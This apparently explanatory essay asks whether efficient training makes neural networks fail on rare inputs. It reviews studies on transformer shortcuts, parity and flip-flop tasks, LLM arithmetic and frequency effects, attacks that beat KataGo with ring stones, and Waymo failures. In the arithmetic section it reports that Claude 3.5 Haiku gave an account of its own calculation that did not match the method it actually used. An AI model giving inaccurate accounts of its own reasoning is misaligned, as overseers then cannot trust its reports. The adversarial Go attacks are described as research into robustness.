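Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in 2016 that learning theory can help explain how evolution produces organisms that cope with new conditions. Rago and colleagues, who include Watson, suggest that plasticity can survive partly because selection is inefficient in the short term. Populations that respond quickly to selection follow whatever is best at the moment. A training method that fits its data very efficiently might likewise remove abilities that the data do not reward, but Rago and colleagues did not test this on trained networks.

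The AI researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2021 that evolution is a poor analogy for how people will build advanced AI. Evolution had to find the brain's learning algorithm by searching, whereas people write learning algorithms. On this view, training a network is more like an animal learning during its life than like the evolution of its species.

The two processes also differ in speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives standard formulas for a new mutation with advantage s in a population of N. Its chance of spreading to the whole population is about 2s, and if it spreads, that takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With a 3% advantage and a population of 100,000, the chance is about 6% and the time is about 768 generations. Gradient training, the usual way to train a neural network, does not have to wait for a useful change to appear by chance, because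 it calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error and then adjusts all the weights together.

Mutational decay has no exact counterpart in a finished network, whose weights stay the same until someone changes them. Further training on different data can damage abilities that the new data do not require. Developers can prevent some of this damage by mixing in old examples, but evolution cannot bring back past conditions.

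Whether AI training favours the arithmetic or the geometric mean depends on how it measures error. Many classifiers and language models train on log loss, which is −ln(q) when the model gives the right answer a probability of q. Minimising the average log loss is the same as maximising the geometric mean of those probabilities. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on 19 examples and 0.001 on the twentieth, while another gives it 0.9 on all 20. The first model has the higher arithmetic mean, 0.94 against 0.90, but its geometric mean is only 0.70. Log loss therefore favours the second model, much as selection favours the careful type in a world with one bad season in 20. Training that rewards a right answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0 maximises the arithmetic mean of successes, so it would not favour the second model.

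Unlike natural selection, developers can also add examples of a disaster before it happens, or give more weight to the few examples they have, as group DRO did for the waterbirds on land.

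## Controlled experiments with small sequence models

Developers can add examples of rare cases only if they know which cases are rare. In a small artificial task they know this exactly, because they write the program that generates the data. They can also compute the right answer for every input and train hundreds of copies of the same network. Researchers have used such tasks to study transformers, the type of network behind most current language models.

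A transformer processes all the items in a sequence at once. It has a fixed number of layers, and in each layer, attention lets every position collect information from earlier ones. A recurrent network, such as an LSTM (long short-term memory), reads one item at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. An LSTM takes 1,000 sequential steps to read 1,000 items, while a 12-layer transformer passes them all through the same 12 layers. If the obvious method for a task takes one step per item, a transformer can solve long examples in one pass only by using a computational shortcut.

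### Fast solutions that are exact

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied these shortcuts mathematically and then trained networks to see what they learned. An automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and an update rule, which gives the next state from the current state and the next input:

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t).

Here q_t is the state after t inputs, σ_t is the t-th input, and δ is the rule. The network receives T inputs and must output all T states.

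A solution is a shortcut if it gives the right states for every sequence of length T and its depth is o(T), meaning that depth divided by T approaches zero as T grows. Depths of √T and log T qualify, but T/2 does not. This definition also allows a table of all the answers, which for 40 binary inputs would need more than a trillion entries. The theorems therefore concern shortcuts whose width, the number of units working in parallel, grows no faster than a fixed power of T.

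Such shortcuts exist for every finite-state automaton, and their depth grows only with the logarithm of T. They combine inputs before working out any states. Suppose a counter starts on square 1 of three squares in a row, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The moves are right, right, right, left.

1. Combine the first two moves. From any square, two moves to the right end on square 3.
2. At the same time, combine the last two. Right then left leads from square 1 to 1, from 2 to 2, and from 3 to 2.
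3. Combine the two results. Square 1 leads to 3, and 3 leads to 2, so the counter ends on square 2.

Each round halves the number of pieces, so 100 moves take seven rounds and a million take 20. No approximation is involved.

Many automata have even shallower shortcuts. Using a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, Liu and colleagues showed that a large class called solvable automata breaks down into memory cells and counters that start again after reaching a maximum, as the days of the week do. A transformer can simulate these parts with a number of layers that depends on the number of states but not on T. For squares in a row, two layers are enough. The first adds up the moves, and the second finds the last time the piece touched a wall, since nothing before that affects its position. For automata outside this class, such as one that tracks five objects as they change places, no constant depth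 is enough at polynomial width unless two families of problems that researchers believe to be different are the same.

So a fast solution to these tasks does not have to be brittle. If a trained transformer fails on unusual sequences of a length it was trained on, the cause is what it learned, not a mathematical limit on shortcuts.

### What training finds

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, including counters, nested brackets, movement along a row of squares and reshuffled objects. Each network was trained on at most about a million random sequences of length 100, far too few to memorise the possibilities. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs at some depth exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. Reaching that accuracy took two layers for a row of nine squares and 13 for shuffling five objects.

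The typical run was often much worse than the best. On parity, the task of tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, four-layer networks reached about 100% accuracy in the best run but only 80.9% in the median run. On an automaton that tracks three separate parities, ten-layer networks reached 100% in the best run and 59% in the median run. These results show that ordinary training can find shortcuts, but not that it does so reliably. The researchers measured accuracy per position, so a network with 99% accuracy still gets an average of one state wrong in each sequence of 100.

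Recurrent networks needed less information during training than transformers. When Liu and colleagues hid most of the correct states for the five-object task, transformers became less accurate, while LSTMs remained accurate.

### Counting ones

For the main test of robustness, the researchers trained transformers on parity with sequences of 40 random bits, on average half of them ones. They then varied the share of ones from 5% to 95%, keeping the length and task the same. The transformers' accuracy fell as the share moved away from 50%. An LSTM made no errors at any share.

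A likely explanation is that the transformer counts the ones and then takes the remainder after division by 2. A network that works step by step needs to learn only four cases, an even or odd state followed by a 0 or a 1, and each occurs about ten times in a typical training sequence. A network that counts has to learn whether each total from 0 to 40 is odd or even, and some of those totals hardly ever occur.

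In 40 random binary digits, the number of ones averages 20, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.2. About one sequence in 450 has 10 or fewer ones, or 30 or more, and about one in 1.3 billion has two or fewer. When each digit has a 5% chance of being a one, about two thirds of sequences have two or fewer.

Liu and colleagues checked the explanation by plotting accuracy against the number of ones. As predicted, accuracy was lower for totals that were less common in training. Small totals caused more trouble than large ones. Every sequence passes through small totals near its start, but in training they nearly always came early, whereas in the test they also came late. Randomly shifting the position labels during training greatly improved accuracy on small totals. These tests support the counting explanation, but the researchers did not trace the calculation through the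 weights.

The same weakness can cause errors even when the test distribution matches the training distribution. A sequence with 33 ones belongs to the training distribution and is no harder for a step-by-step method than any other. If no such sequence appears in the training sample, a network that counts the ones has had no chance to learn that 33 is odd.

In this example, the computational shortcut of counting and then taking an exact remainder is correct for every sequence. But training teaches the network the remainder only for common totals, so it learns a statistical shortcut that fits the training data and fails elsewhere. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to an intermediate quantity, here the count, that the step-by-step method never uses and the training data cover poorly. Learning the remaining totals would fix the network without making it slower. So would a component that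 repeats every two numbers, such as a sine function, because it would not have to learn each total separately.

Longer sequences are a different test because they contain totals and positions absent from training. The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs on parity and nested brackets at length 40, then tested them at lengths from 8 to 128. Beyond 40, the transformers' accuracy dropped sharply, while the LSTMs' accuracy stayed perfect. Shifting the position labels helped but did not solve the problem. The theory allows this failure because it guarantees a correct network for each length but not a single network that is correct for all lengths.

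### Writing down each state

A transformer can also work step by step if it writes down intermediate results. In scratchpad training, an early form of chain of thought, the network learns to predict each state from the previous state and the current input. Once trained, it outputs one state at a time and uses each to compute the next, so 40 digits take 40 sequential runs instead of one.

Liu and colleagues found that the scratchpad alone did not improve performance on longer sequences, because the network could ignore the written states and use the old parallel method. They therefore added a recency bias, which makes attention favour nearby items. With both changes, the transformer remained accurate when the share of ones or the sequence length changed.

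This remedy gives up the speed of the shortcut. The extra time alone may not explain the network's robustness, because the experiment also showed the network the intermediate states during training and gave its attention a new preference. Since the scratchpad alone did not help with longer sequences, extra steps appear to be useful only if the network relies on them. Some developers use length penalties, which discourage these extra steps.

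### Remembering one bit

In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023), the same team, Liu, Ash and colleagues, looked for the simplest task on which transformers make rare mistakes. They used sequences built from three kinds of instruction, each followed by a 0 or a 1. "Write" stores the digit, "ignore" has no effect, and "read" asks for the digit stored last. After "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 1, read", the answer is 0. A two-layer transformer can represent an exact solution.

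Each sequence had 256 instructions. The researchers trained on one mix of instructions and also tested on two others, which made rare patterns common. The last column below gives the chance that a read late in the sequence came more than 100 instructions after the most recent write.

| Sequences | Ignore | Write | Read | Reads tested | Last write over 100 instructions back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
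| Same mix as in training | 80% | 10% | 10% | 26,508 | 0.003% |
| Sparse | 98% | 1% | 1% | 353,875 | 37% |
| Dense | 10% | 45% | 45% | 345,781 | Practically never |

The team trained 500 copies of the standard transformer, which had six layers and 19 million parameters. Apart from a few runs in which training had clearly failed, the transformers made no errors on the familiar mix. By the rule of three, an error-free test of that size puts the failure rate below roughly 1 in 8,800 reads. On the two unfamiliar mixes, however, most copies made occasional mistakes. Their error rates varied widely between copies, and even between points in the same training run.

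An LSTM with 133,000 parameters, trained on a twentieth as many sequences as the transformer, made no errors in any of 100 runs. The more robust model was also smaller and took less training. The transformer's advantage was that it used fewer sequential steps.

Dense sequences contain about 115 writes, compared with about 26 in training, so attention can fall on many more outdated digits. Distance does not explain the transformers' errors on these sequences, because the last write is usually only one or two instructions back.

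Liu and colleagues give two reasons why attention can fail. Attention gives every earlier position a score and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Suppose the right position scores 5 points above all the others. With 20 positions, it receives 89% of the attention, but with 500 it receives only 23%, because the small shares of the other positions add up. A network can avoid this by concentrating its attention on one position, but it may then concentrate on the wrong one, for example the first write in the sequence instead of the last.

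### Attempts to remove the errors

Adding rare sequences to the training data worked best by a wide margin. When Liu and colleagues trained on a mixture that included sparse and dense sequences, errors became far less common on every type of sequence. In 6 of 25 runs, they found no errors. This agrees with the parity result, because the network failed on cases it had not been trained on and improved once it was trained on them.

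Training on three or ten times as much data from the original mix had a much smaller effect. It reduced errors on sparse sequences but increased them on dense ones. Repeating the same data more often had a similar result.

The researchers tried 2, 4, 6 and 8 layers at different widths and found no consistent relation between model size and the error rate on rare sequences. This is evidence against a simple version of the strong claim, because adding layers should have reduced the mistakes if a shortage of sequential steps caused them. However, every depth they tested was enough for an exact solution, so the experiment does not show what happens when a model has too few layers for one.

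Other changes helped with either sparse or dense sequences. Randomly switching off half the values that represent each symbol during training cut errors on sparse sequences by a factor of about 100. A penalty for spreading attention thinly also helped with sparse sequences. Using position labels that stayed fixed during training helped most with dense sequences. Changing the optimiser's settings made no significant difference. Across 10,625 transformers, the team found no setting that reliably removed all errors without rare sequences in the training data.

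### Two ways to track a shuffle

Training can also produce more than one fast method for a single task. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements. Most of the experiments started from Pythia, a family of models already trained on ordinary text.

The researchers found two mechanisms. One combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, as in the example with three squares. The other starts with a parity heuristic. Any rearrangement can be made through a series of swaps, and the number of swaps needed for a given rearrangement is either always odd or always even. Adding up these parities rules out half of the possible final orders, leaving 60 of the 120 for five objects. The model then uses a pairwise method to choose among the rest. The researchers found no sign that any model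 worked through the rearrangements one at a time.

To tell the mechanisms apart, the team measured what information each layer contained and replaced parts of a model's internal activity with activity from a different input. The results match the two proposed mechanisms, but the researchers say other calculations could produce the same results.

Both types of model were nearly perfect up to about the length used in training and then became much less accurate, though models without the parity heuristic generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than models with it. In the models that used the heuristic, the parity of the answer remained correct at lengths where the full answer was already wrong. The calculation that had to determine what parity left undecided failed before the heuristic did. It seems brittle and may partly depend on memorised cases.

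The more robust models also tended to learn faster and fit the training data better, so learning speed does not explain why some models learned the less robust method in this task. Which method a model learned depended mainly on its design and starting weights, and hardly at all on its size. Models with the GPT-2 design split about evenly between the methods. Pythia models usually learned the pairwise method if they were pretrained on text and the parity method if they were not. The order of the training examples could also change which method a model learned.

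Li and colleagues could also influence which method a model learned by changing its preliminary training. Models first trained on parity alone adopted the parity heuristic, while those first trained on artificial documents with recurring topics always learned the pairwise method. Preliminary training on random symbols had no effect. A model's earlier training can therefore affect how far it generalises, even when its final task and data are the same.

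### How varied data changes the method

In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out how varied the training data must be for a network to learn the robust method in a simple copying task. A special symbol, the trigger, appears twice in a sequence. When it appears the second time, the network has to repeat the symbol that followed it the first time.

One solution is to find the earlier trigger and copy the symbol after it. Researchers call an attention mechanism that does this an induction head. The other solution uses only positions. In the training data, the number of irrelevant symbols before the first trigger, ℓ, equals the number between the first answer and the second trigger. If ℓ is 3, the first trigger is at position 4, the answer at 5 and the second trigger at 9. The network can add 1 to the last position, halve the result and copy the symbol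 at that position. This works on all the training data. But if one irrelevant symbol comes before the first trigger and five come after the answer, the second trigger is still at position 9 while the answer is at position 3, so the rule copies the wrong symbol.

In this network, the positional rule is a statistical shortcut, but it doesn't save computation. A single attention layer can carry out either method with the same amount of arithmetic, but only because the researchers included the previous symbol in the input at each position. Without that information in the input, an induction head typically needs two layers.

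Training on several values of ℓ weakens the positional rule because each value links a different pair of positions. The trigger rule is the same for all of them, so every example strengthens it. If q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with length ℓ, the balance depends on

R = (largest value of q_ℓ/ℓ) / (sum of all values of q_ℓ/ℓ).

R is 1 when every sequence has ℓ = 3, and about 0.27 when ℓ is equally likely to be any number from 3 to 8. Kawata and colleagues proved that their network learns the trigger rule when R is below a threshold, and fails on some rearranged sequences when R is above another. Both thresholds are proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of different triggers. More triggers make the robust rule harder to learn because each one appears in fewer examples.

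The result also connects robustness with the amount of computation needed for training. Attention compares every position with every other, so its computation grows roughly with the square of the sequence length ℓ. The table uses ℓ² to measure this computation, for five triggers and a threshold of exactly 1/5.

| Lengths in the training data | R | Average cost per sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
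| 1 to 5, each as common as its length (5 is five times as common as 1) | 0.20 | 15 |
| 5 to 12, equally common | 0.20 | 77.5 |
| 1 to 83, equally common | 0.20 | 2,338 |

A developer who cared only about the compute used per sequence would train on the shortest sequences, and the model would learn the positional rule. The mix in the second row meets the threshold with the least compute, but it uses 15 times as much. Simply widening the range of lengths can waste a lot of compute, as in the last row, because short sequences strengthen the positional rule more than long ones.

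The proof applies to a one-layer network after one large training step on each of its two sets of weights, and it does not give exact thresholds. Kawata and colleagues therefore also trained a three-layer transformer in the usual way. Greater variety again improved accuracy on rearranged sequences and reduced positional errors, though more gradually. As in the flip-flop study, the data determined much of the outcome, but here the training sequences did not need to include rearranged cases.

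### A formula that needs a longer history

Some shortcuts are exact wherever a network can use them but are not available for every prediction. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained transformers on sequences in which each number depends on earlier ones. In one example, each number is the sum of the previous three, with the remainder taken after division by 127:

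q_t = q_{t−1} + q_{t−2} + q_{t−3}.

The same rule gives q_{t−1} as the sum of the three numbers before it. Subtracting one equation from the other leads to

q_t = 2q_{t−1} − q_{t−4}.

This formula uses two earlier numbers instead of three. In the sequence 1, 2, 3, 6, 11, it correctly gives 11 as 2 × 6 − 1. But it needs the number four places back, so it cannot produce the 6, the first number the network has to predict. Chen and colleagues call this gap the shortcut's delay, which is one prediction in this case. They use "shortcut" to mean a formula with fewer terms, not a solution with fewer sequential steps.

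The delay determined what the transformers learned. With delays of 1 and 3, they soon learned the shortcut but learned the original rule poorly, so their first few predictions were inaccurate. With delays of 5 and 7, they learned the shortcut first and the original rule later. With delays of 9 and 13, they tended to learn the original rule directly. Training adds up the errors at all positions, so a shortcut that fails on only a few predictions leaves little error for further training to correct.

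When Chen and colleagues made an error on the first prediction count 40 times as much, the shortcut phase disappeared and the networks learned the original rule, but they took longer to become accurate at later positions. Like group DRO on the waterbirds, this weighting emphasizes cases that average error neglects. Shortcuts were not always harmful. When each number depended on the previous four, the networks succeeded on rules that had a two-term shortcut and had much more difficulty with the others the team tried.

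### Learning a case without seeing its answer

In the parity and flip-flop experiments, transformers failed on cases that were absent or very rare in the training data. Gray (2026) reports an exception in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*. The task is to predict the next state of a row of cells that all change at once. A cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and otherwise becomes 0. Gray chose one of the eight possible three-cell patterns and never scored the network's answer for it.

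Similarity to other patterns doesn't help here. If the hidden pattern is 111, whose answer is 1, the most similar patterns, 110, 101 and 011, all have the answer 0. Gray proved that several standard methods based on similarity must get the hidden case wrong.

A two-layer transformer sometimes gave the right answer for the hidden pattern. It had to predict four time steps in a row, using each prediction as input for the next, so a wrong answer for the hidden pattern caused errors in later cells, which training did score. After a short training period, 8 of 80 runs succeeded. When Gray trained for longer on patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 runs succeeded.

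A second task used a wider neighbourhood, with 32 patterns, 8 of them hidden. All ten runs succeeded when training could trace a later error back through every step. One run in ten succeeded when the network rounded its predictions to 0 or 1 between steps, which makes errors harder to trace. No runs succeeded when the network predicted only one step, and accuracy was then about the same as for a constant guess.

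This preprint has a single author, at the company Kortical, and its experiments are small. Still, it shows that, contrary to what the other studies might suggest, a model can learn a case that never appears with its answer in the training data if mistakes on that case have consequences that training measures. The worked example with λ assumed that a rare case missing from the sample has no effect on training, which is true of many tasks but not of this one.

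### From small tasks to large models

Artificial tasks help researchers separate explanations that are mixed together in ordinary data. On parity, they can change how often a total appears without making it harder to compute. On the flip-flop task, they can prove that a small transformer can solve it perfectly, so its mistakes cannot come from a lack of capacity. They can also train enough copies to check whether a single successful run was lucky.

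The results do not show how often large language models use the same methods. Liu and colleagues suggested in 2023 that attention failures cause some of these models' factual and reasoning errors, but did not test this directly. They turned the flip-flop task into a story in which Alice switches a light on or off while Bob eats fruit. Models with up to 20 billion parameters, which are old and small by present standards, became less accurate as the story grew longer. Nobody could say how unusual these stories were compared with the models' training data, and the models had to work out the task from an example. Large models' arithmetic mistakes raise the same difficulty.

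None of these studies rewarded a network for answering faster. A transformer and an LSTM differ in the number of sequential steps they take, but also in how they store information and which rules they learn easily. A direct test of the strong claim would be to train the same design on the same data under several limits on sequential steps, until all versions were equally accurate on common totals. If the networks with the tightest limits then made the most mistakes on rare totals, speed pressure would be a much more likely cause than it is on the present evidence.

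## Large trained systems on unusual inputs

The networks in those experiments were small, and researchers had designed many of the tasks to expose mistakes. Companies try to make language models and driverless cars reliable and test them heavily, but these systems still fail on some unusual inputs. Outside researchers seldom know how often such inputs occurred in training and usually can't retrain the system with a different time limit, so it is hard for them to tell whether speed pressure caused a failure.

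### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four language models do calculations such as 226 − 68 when they have to answer immediately. They replaced the activity of one part of a model with its activity during a different calculation, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the answer changed. In the 8-billion-parameter model Llama3-8B, a few attention components copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, where the later layers work out the answer.

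Each operation needed only about 200 neurons (individual units) in each of these layers, or 1.5%. Most of them respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to features such as an even first number. No single pattern is enough to produce 158, but several together can be. For example, a result between 150 and 180 that ends in 8 can only be 158, 168 or 178.

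The researchers could match 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a rule of this kind. The full set of components they identified, including the attention components, accounted for 96% of the model's performance on calculations it got right. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95% on calculations that fitted the rule, and generally fell less on others.

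On average, more neurons matched the calculations that the model got wrong than the ones it got right, so a shortage of rules does not explain the errors. The matching neurons added slightly less to the score of the correct answer when the model was wrong, and some neurons stayed inactive on calculations that fitted their pattern.

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic published an analysis showing how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku can combine partial rules to get an exact sum. For 36 + 59, one part of the model estimates a total of about 92, while another works out from the 6 and the 9 that the answer ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The result is always right if the estimate is off by less than 5, but an error slightly over 5 makes the answer wrong by 10. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the calculation, it described the school method of carrying the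 1, so a model's own explanation is poor evidence of the method it used.

These weaknesses matter less when a model can write out a long calculation digit by digit, or pass it to a calculator or a short program. They can still cause errors when a model answers immediately, or does a small calculation in the middle of a longer argument without writing out the steps.

Ordinary language-model training does not reward faster arithmetic. Answering immediately limits the number of sequential steps a network can take, but exact addition needs few, because the network can combine carries in pairs. Scarce data is another possible cause. There are about half a million additions of two whole numbers that total at most 1,000, and many probably appear rarely in text. The input format may also be a cause. Llama3-8B reads each number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, so it would have to recover the digits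 before adding them in columns. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read one digit at a time may work differently.

### Common answers and common tasks

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of frequency more directly in *Embers of Autoregression*. Because language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of existing text, the researchers expected them to be more accurate when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks, including simple ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet.

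| Task for GPT-4 | What varied | Accuracy in the more likely case | Accuracy in the less likely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Likelihood of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Likelihood of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encode a sentence in a cipher | Likelihood of the input | 21% | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a word game | How common the version of the game is | 42% | 23% |

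The mistakes were often closer to familiar text than the correct answers were. In one example, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29; the number 30 is more common in writing. In another, when asked to swap certain words in a meaningless sequence, it instead produced something closer to an ordinary sentence.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) connects this pattern with Bayesian reasoning, which weighs how common an answer is against how well it fits the evidence. Suppose a model decodes a cipher imprecisely. The correct but strange message fits the letters 50 times as well as a familiar sentence, but the familiar sentence is 1,000 times as common, so the odds favour it by 20 to 1. If the model decoded every letter exactly, the familiar sentence would not fit at all, and its frequency would not matter. Relying on frequency is useful when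 the evidence is unclear, as in a noisy recording, but a cipher leaves no such uncertainty.

Comparing common and rare versions of a task separates the effect of rarity from that of difficulty. A cipher that shifts each letter 13 places is over 100 times as common on the internet as one that shifts each letter 12 places, but both take the same steps to decode. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sample sentence from the 13-place cipher but wrongly decoded the same sentence from the 12-place cipher as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

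A follow-up by the same group, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), tested OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. o1 did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks but was still more accurate in likely cases than unlikely ones. Companies have since replaced all these models, so the figures do not show how large the gap is today. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* repeats the original GPT-4 figures without testing a newer system.

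Frequency in the training data explains these results well, and the GPT-4 experiments didn't vary the time available. The improvement in o1 fits the idea that more computation helps, but o1's training also differed from that of the earlier models, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the additional time.

### Circular groups in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The strongest programs learn by playing against themselves. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program uses this output to search through possible continuations.

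In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture. The attacker otherwise plays badly enough to lose to human amateurs.

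People can use the same trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The expert even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an enormous advantage.

More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. The table includes later results from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), which tested versions with various defences. In each row below the first four, the researchers trained a new attacker or adapted an old one.

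| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | None | 100% |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original KataGo | 1 million | 82% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 72% |
| Retrained, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Retrained, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Retrained, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Retrained, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
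| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a different network design | 65,536 | 78% |

The results for 1 million and 10 million positions come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The fall from 97% to 72% is too large to be due to chance. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on powerful home computers.

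Search helps only partly, because it relies on the network it is meant to correct. The network determines which continuations the program examines most, and it also rates the resulting positions. If the network rates a ring as safe, the search may have to reach positions close to the capture before that rating changes.

KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the attack was under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a retrained version that searched only 32 positions per move. But with further training, the attacker learned slightly different rings that still worked. Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack without rings that won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

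They then trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds, with 18% of KataGo's training games played against the attacker. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker trained with less than 5% as much computing power won 81% of games against it when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. At 4,096 positions, a later version of that attacker won only 4%, so the defence and the search together largely stopped this attack. The last attacker from the nine rounds was more effective, as the table shows.

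Scarce data explains part of this. Rings were presumably rare when KataGo played against itself, and training on examples of them helped it defend against the original attack. But even after training on many examples, KataGo still lost to new kinds of rings that people find easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is responsible, because a program that plays only itself may never have to correct a faulty way of judging groups.

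KataGo's developer had suggested another explanation, closer to a limit on computation. The original network combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, so it might have learned a local rule that fails on large groups. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, whose attention can connect distant points directly. It also lost to rings, and misjudged them even on 11 by 11 boards, which are smaller than the usual 19 by 19. This counts against the local-rule explanation, although the researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

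Efficient training doesn't seem to cause the weakness either. KataGo uses several techniques that make its training far more efficient than that of ELF OpenGo, an earlier superhuman program, but human players have beaten ELF OpenGo with rings too.

The effect of search is nevertheless some of the best evidence here that time per answer matters in rare cases. At 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, so it would gain little from searching more in ordinary games against people. Against the attacker, more search raised KataGo's share of wins from about 3% to 28%. A user who reduced the search to save time would notice almost no loss in ordinary games but would make the program easier to exploit.

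### Driverless cars in unusual conditions

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. When a car's software needs help, it can send a question to a remote worker as a slow fallback. This arrangement failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, after a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of the city.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a person a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Waymo's cars delayed one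 ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 30 workers each answer one request a minute, and each of 1,500 cars sends a request every two hours. The workers receive 12.5 requests a minute and easily keep up. If a power cut makes each moving car send a request every ten minutes, 150 arrive in the first minute. After five minutes, more than 400 cars are waiting, and the queue eventually levels off at about 1,200. The fallback works when rare cases are isolated, but not when many occur at once.

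Some of the stalled taxis were also blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS). Software that treats each car as independent may not determine which one has to move first.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as an extra precaution when its service was new, and they took too long when thousands of signals went dark, so too little caution was not the cause of this failure. Waymo's remedy is to give the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross intersections "more decisively". A shortage of remote workers may also have contributed, but at a city hearing in March 2026 the company declined to disclose how many it has relative to its fleet size.

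School buses caused a different failure. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped correctly but then drove on too early. Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software already had a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After the change, the software sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus and needing to move.

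By Waymo's account, two features that were each meant to be useful combined badly. It doesn't mention a lack of training examples or an attempt to save computing time. One of the features favoured keeping traffic moving, but that concerns speed on the road, not pressure to compute an answer quickly.

Police or other authorities issued 12 citations for this behaviour in about seven weeks. NHTSA estimated that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, which gives roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. Most of those miles involved no stopped school bus, so this rate doesn't measure how reliably the cars behave when they meet one. To measure that, an investigator would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met and how many violations went without a citation.

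Waymo finished updating the software in November 2025. NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations under review happened after it, according to the Reuters story *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* in The Straits Times. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

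At least one of the later violations had a human cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker a prompt to confirm whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers were making the same mistake.

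In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, but it only slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with this defect and leaves the cause blank. According to another NHTSA recall notice, the cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. In both cases, Waymo first restricted where or when the cars could drive while it worked on new software. These restrictions make the rare input less likely but don't make the software better at handling it.

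### Separating speed from scarce data

Suppose a system makes errors on 20% of rare inputs. The table gives invented error rates for three possible explanations.

| How the system was built and used | Only data matters | Only time matters | Either one helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few rare examples, little time | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Few rare examples, ample time | 20% | 2% | 5% |
| Many rare examples, little time | 2% | 20% | 5% |
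| Many rare examples, ample time | 2% | 2% | 2% |

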